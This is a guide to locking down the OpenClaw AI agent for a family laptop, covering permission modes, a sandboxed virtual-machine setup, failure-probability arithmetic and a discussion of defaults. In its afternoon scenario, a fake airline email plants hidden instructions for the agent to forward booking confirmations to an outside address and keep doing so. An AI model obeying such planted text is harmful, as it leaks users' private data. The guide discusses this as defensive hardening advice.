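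These settings come mostly from OpenClaw's November 2026 documentation. The latest stable release was then 2026.11.3, dated November 10, according to Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026). Some defaults have become stricter and others looser, so it makes sense to recheck the settings after each update. In May 2026, the fallback for a prompt that nobody could answer was "full", which added no restriction, but by November it was "deny". OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), however, warns that agents with session tools can now read other agents' conversations unless the owner restricts this.

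### What OpenClaw allows by default

Each conversation with the agent is a session, and OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* lists four modes for sessions. The agent's workspace is the folder it normally works in.

| Mode | Files | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Reads the workspace | Blocked |
| Ask me | Reads and changes the workspace | The owner decides on any command not already on an approved list |
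| Auto-review | Reads and changes the workspace | A model allows the command, denies it or asks the owner |
| Full access | No limit | No prompts |

If the owner doesn't choose a mode, the session follows the general settings. On a standard installation these give full access, which the menu shows as "Default (Full Access)". Switching to a stricter mode partway through a task cancels any waiting prompts but doesn't undo finished actions or commands that have already started.

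Command approvals have their own setting, with five values: deny, allowlist, ask, auto and full (the default). OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends auto for programming agents that need to run commands on the real computer. A preset called "cautious" can be applied with one command and makes OpenClaw ask before running anything not on the approved list. This is the quickest improvement available, but according to OpenClaw, an approved command can still change any file that the underlying account can. The "Always allow here" option covers only one exact command in one folder.

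Once the owner turns on the sandbox, its default settings give the agent an empty workspace, no network connection for its commands and no control of the owner's browser, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing*. The Gateway runs outside the sandbox, and so do plug-ins, which run inside the Gateway.

Only the owner can use the "gateway" tool, which reads OpenClaw's settings and starts updates. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, this is because the settings can expose secrets. The agent can still propose lasting changes to OpenClaw, and in full access OpenClaw applies the permitted ones without asking. These can include installing a plug-in, even if the agent isn't allowed to run commands directly. Setting `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to `false` sends every proposed change to the owner for approval.

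The command `openclaw security audit` looks for risky settings. For example, it warns if the owner has turned off file editing but left shell commands available without a sandbox. Adding `--fix` tightens the permissions on OpenClaw's own files and limits who can use the agent in group chats. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, it doesn't disable tools, replace passwords or change network exposure. None of the documented checks warns a single owner who has left the sandbox off, so the audit can find no problems even when the agent is able to delete every photo on the computer.

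| Setting | Default | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On, holding copies of the files for the job |
| File access | Everything the owner's account can open | One folder per task |
| Shell commands | Run on the computer without prompts | Run freely only inside the sandbox |
| Changes to OpenClaw itself | Automatic in full access | The owner approves each one |
| Other agents' conversations | Readable | Separate |
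| Standing approvals for scheduled jobs | Last until the owner revokes them | Expire |
| A prompt nobody can answer | Denied | Denied |

### Building the setup

1. The owner creates a virtual machine on the laptop and installs OpenClaw inside it, with no permanent shared folder and no shared clipboard. This encloses the Gateway and its plug-ins too. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), an advisory on OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is stricter. It advises against using a main personal device that holds sensitive data, and warns that a virtual machine may not isolate the agent well enough without further safeguards. A spare laptop would be better if the family has one, and could keep working when the family laptop is closed.
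2. Inside the virtual machine, the owner turns on the sandbox for every session and creates three agents with separate workspaces. The first sorts files and has no internet access. The second reads mail. The third searches for travel with a browser that runs in its own container. IMDA also recommends several narrow agents over one "all-powerful" agent. The owner then sets session visibility to "self" and turns off messaging between agents, so that the three can't read each other's conversations.
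3. The mail agent gets its own email address and a read-only token for it. A filter in the main account forwards messages from airlines, the school and a few contacts. It must not forward password-reset links or anything from the bank, because anyone who can read a reset link may be able to take over the account behind it. The main email password and the bank login never enter the virtual machine.
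4. For each file job, the owner copies the relevant files into the first agent's workspace. The agent changes the copies, and the owner compares them with the originals before copying anything back.
5. Commands inside the sandbox run without prompts, since they can reach only copies. Commands outside it stay blocked. The owner confirms changes to OpenClaw's settings, and personally sends emails and pays for trips. An owner who skips the virtual machine and runs commands on the laptop itself should choose "auto" instead.
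6. The mail and travel agents never get the tools for reading settings, scheduling jobs, starting helper agents or messaging other sessions. OpenClaw recommends denying these four to any agent that handles text from strangers. The mail agent also gets no shell, web or chat-sending tools. "Elevated" commands, which bypass the sandbox, are off for all three.
7. The owner starts with no skills from ClawHub. If a job later needs one, the owner reads its instructions, installs a fixed version and gives it only to the agent that needs it.
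8. The family's backup goes to an external drive that the owner connects only while the virtual machine is off. The owner also saves a clean snapshot of the virtual machine before its first job. IMDA treats rebuilding from a clean state as a normal response to a compromise, and a snapshot makes this a matter of minutes.
9. To stop the agent, the owner sends "stop openclaw" as a message by itself. A February 2026 release added this and similar phrases, according to OpenClaw (2026), but a longer sentence containing the word "stop" may not count. If the agent continues, the owner shuts down the virtual machine from the laptop, which the agent can't prevent, and cancels its mail token.

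Only the owner's chat account should be able to give the agent instructions. IMDA notes that OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone in a shared channel, so the family group chat is a poor place for the agent.

Before relying on this setup, the owner should check that its restrictions work. IMDA recommends asking for things the agent shouldn't be able to do, such as opening a forbidden file. The owner could ask the file agent to fetch a web page and the mail agent to send a test message, and both requests should fail.

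| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rename or move copied files | Runs without a prompt | The originals are elsewhere |
| Delete a copied file | Runs, and the owner sees it in the comparison | The owner can copy the file in again |
| Replace the originals | The owner does it by hand | A mistake could damage the family's files |
| Read forwarded mail | Read-only token | The agent can't delete or send anything |
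| Draft an email | Runs, with the text shown in the chat | The owner can edit it |
| Send an email | The owner sends it from the main account | Nobody can reliably recall it |
| Search for flights | Separate agent without files or mail | Travel sites contain text from strangers |
| Pay for a trip | The owner pays in their own browser | Money may be hard to recover, and IMDA advises against using OpenClaw for financial transactions |
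| Open tax files or saved passwords | Never, because they aren't in the virtual machine | Nobody can undo a disclosure |
| Install a skill or change settings | The owner approves the exact change | It could weaken the other controls |

With this setup, the owner gives up some convenience and has to copy files in and out, paste drafts into the mail program and complete bookings personally. Someone who mainly wanted an assistant to answer email overnight would be disappointed.

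### One day with the agent

In the morning, the owner copies 420 scans and downloads into the workspace and asks the file agent to sort them by year and type. The agent opens the scans, writes a script and runs it in the sandbox. The owner checks the new folders against the originals, then copies the new folders back. Even though the task went as planned, the model provider has received the text of every scan the agent opened. Neither the sandbox nor the virtual machine prevents this, so the owner should remove medical letters before copying the batch.

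Later, the agent finds a receipt and needs last year's tax return to check whether the owner has already claimed the expense. It searches for the Taxes folder and finds nothing, because the folder exists only on the laptop, outside the virtual machine. The agent reports that it needs the file, and the owner can either copy the relevant page into the virtual machine or check it personally. The weak point is now the owner, who may be tempted to save time by copying the entire folder.

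In the afternoon, someone sends a fake airline message that gets through the forwarding filter. The message contains hidden instructions for the agent to send all booking confirmations to an outside address and to remember to keep doing so. Even if the agent obeys, it can't send the confirmations because it has no tool for sending mail or opening web pages. But it might still put a false phone number or a dangerous link in its next draft, and the instructions may survive in its saved memory. If a draft looks odd, the owner should inspect the memory files or restore the clean snapshot.

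In the evening, the owner copies a folder of holiday photos into the agent's workspace and asks it to remove duplicates. The agent treats edited photos as duplicates of the originals and deletes 35 that the family wanted to keep. The sandbox allows this because the agent has permission to change files in its workspace. The comparison shows 35 missing files, and the photos on the laptop are untouched. If the owner doesn't check the comparison and replaces the laptop's folder with the agent's version, only the external drive will still have the deleted photos.

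### Multiplying the chances of failure

The photo example has three layers that must all fail before the family loses anything for good. The inputs here are illustrative, for one year of use:

- The chance that the agent wrongly deletes or overwrites copies of irreplaceable files is 30%.
- The chance that the owner then copies the mistake over the originals is 20%.
- The chance that the external drive can't restore them is 5%.

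If the failures are independent, the chance of permanent loss is 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.3% a year. With the default settings, the agent works directly on the originals, so there is no second layer of protection. If the backup drive also stays plugged in, where the agent can erase it, the chance that the backup can't restore the files might be 40%, which raises the risk to 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12% a year. The true values could be very different, but most of the improvement comes from working on copies and unplugging a drive, neither of which requires a better model.

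Multiplication gives the wrong answer if one event can defeat several layers together. Suppose the owner replaces the external drive with an online backup that fails equally rarely, and keeps the photos in a synced online library. Both accounts let the user reset the password through the main email account. A thief who steals that one login can delete the library, which also removes the photos from the laptop, and then delete the backup. If the chance of such a theft is 1% a year, and the thief destroys both copies half the time, the total is

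0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.003 ≈ 0.8%

The stolen login accounts for more than half of the total. Reducing the online backup's failure rate from 5% to 1% would lower the total to 0.56%. Going back to the unplugged drive would lower it to about 0.32%, because the thief can't reach the drive. Two-step sign-in on the main email account also helps by making the theft less likely.

The Gateway is another shared point of failure, since all three agents depend on it. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis* warns that anyone who reaches its configuration files may be able to take the keys for the model provider. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits found 24 flaws in OpenClaw, none of them critical. The project has fixed those that needed action. Some of the flaws caused restrictions to be lost as a request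 passed through several steps. A similar flaw could remove the separation between the mail and travel agents and expose both to the same attacker. To reach the laptop's own files, the attacker would also need a flaw in the virtual machine.

The owner can also cause the review and the backup to fail together. Someone tired enough to accept a bad batch of photos without looking may have left the backup drive connected too.

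### Who sets the defaults

Few households will go through nine steps, so the defaults matter more than the best possible setup. OpenClaw's maintainers have the most direct control over those defaults. When they introduced auto mode, they said, "We are not changing the default today," but added that they might later make auto mode the default for more users. They want to protect people "without taking away operator choice." A stricter default would preserve that choice, because anyone who wants full access could still select it.

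Turning on the sandbox for new installations would help most. The standard sandbox needs Docker, which many home users don't have, and an agent with an empty workspace and no network can do very little. The installer would therefore have to set up the container and ask which folder the agent may use. Until it does, the security audit could warn every owner whose sandbox is off.

Operating-system makers can protect people who never open OpenClaw's settings. Apple could add a read-only option to its new folder choices, and Microsoft could let owners grant access to each personal folder separately. Either company could offer a ready-made virtual machine for agents, which would remove the hardest step of this setup.

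Email services could offer a permission to write drafts but not send them. Google currently combines drafting and sending in one permission, so the mail agent here has to put its drafts in the chat. Email services could also hide password-reset messages from agents. Payment services could issue cards that work for one seller up to a fixed amount. OpenClaw's approval prompts can already show the payee and the exact amount, but only if the payment tool supplies them.

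Public bodies can give advice, or they can press the companies and projects that choose the defaults. IMDA's advisory, published on May 14, 2026, mostly gives advice. It reports more than 400 known flaws in OpenClaw by late April, over ten of them critical, and describes the settings as "permissive by default". It argues that accepting the risks of broad access "should be an intentional decision, and not the result of default configurations". It also recommends that the system itself enforce approvals and that stop controls be kept where the agent can't change them.

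This is sound advice, and most of it agrees with the evidence on permissions and undo. But IMDA leaves nearly all the work to users, and some of its measures, such as sending all outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy, are realistic only for an organisation. A public body could also test each major release with its default settings and publish which files a new user's agent can read, delete and send. That would give maintainers a reason to improve the defaults, which would protect people who never read an advisory.
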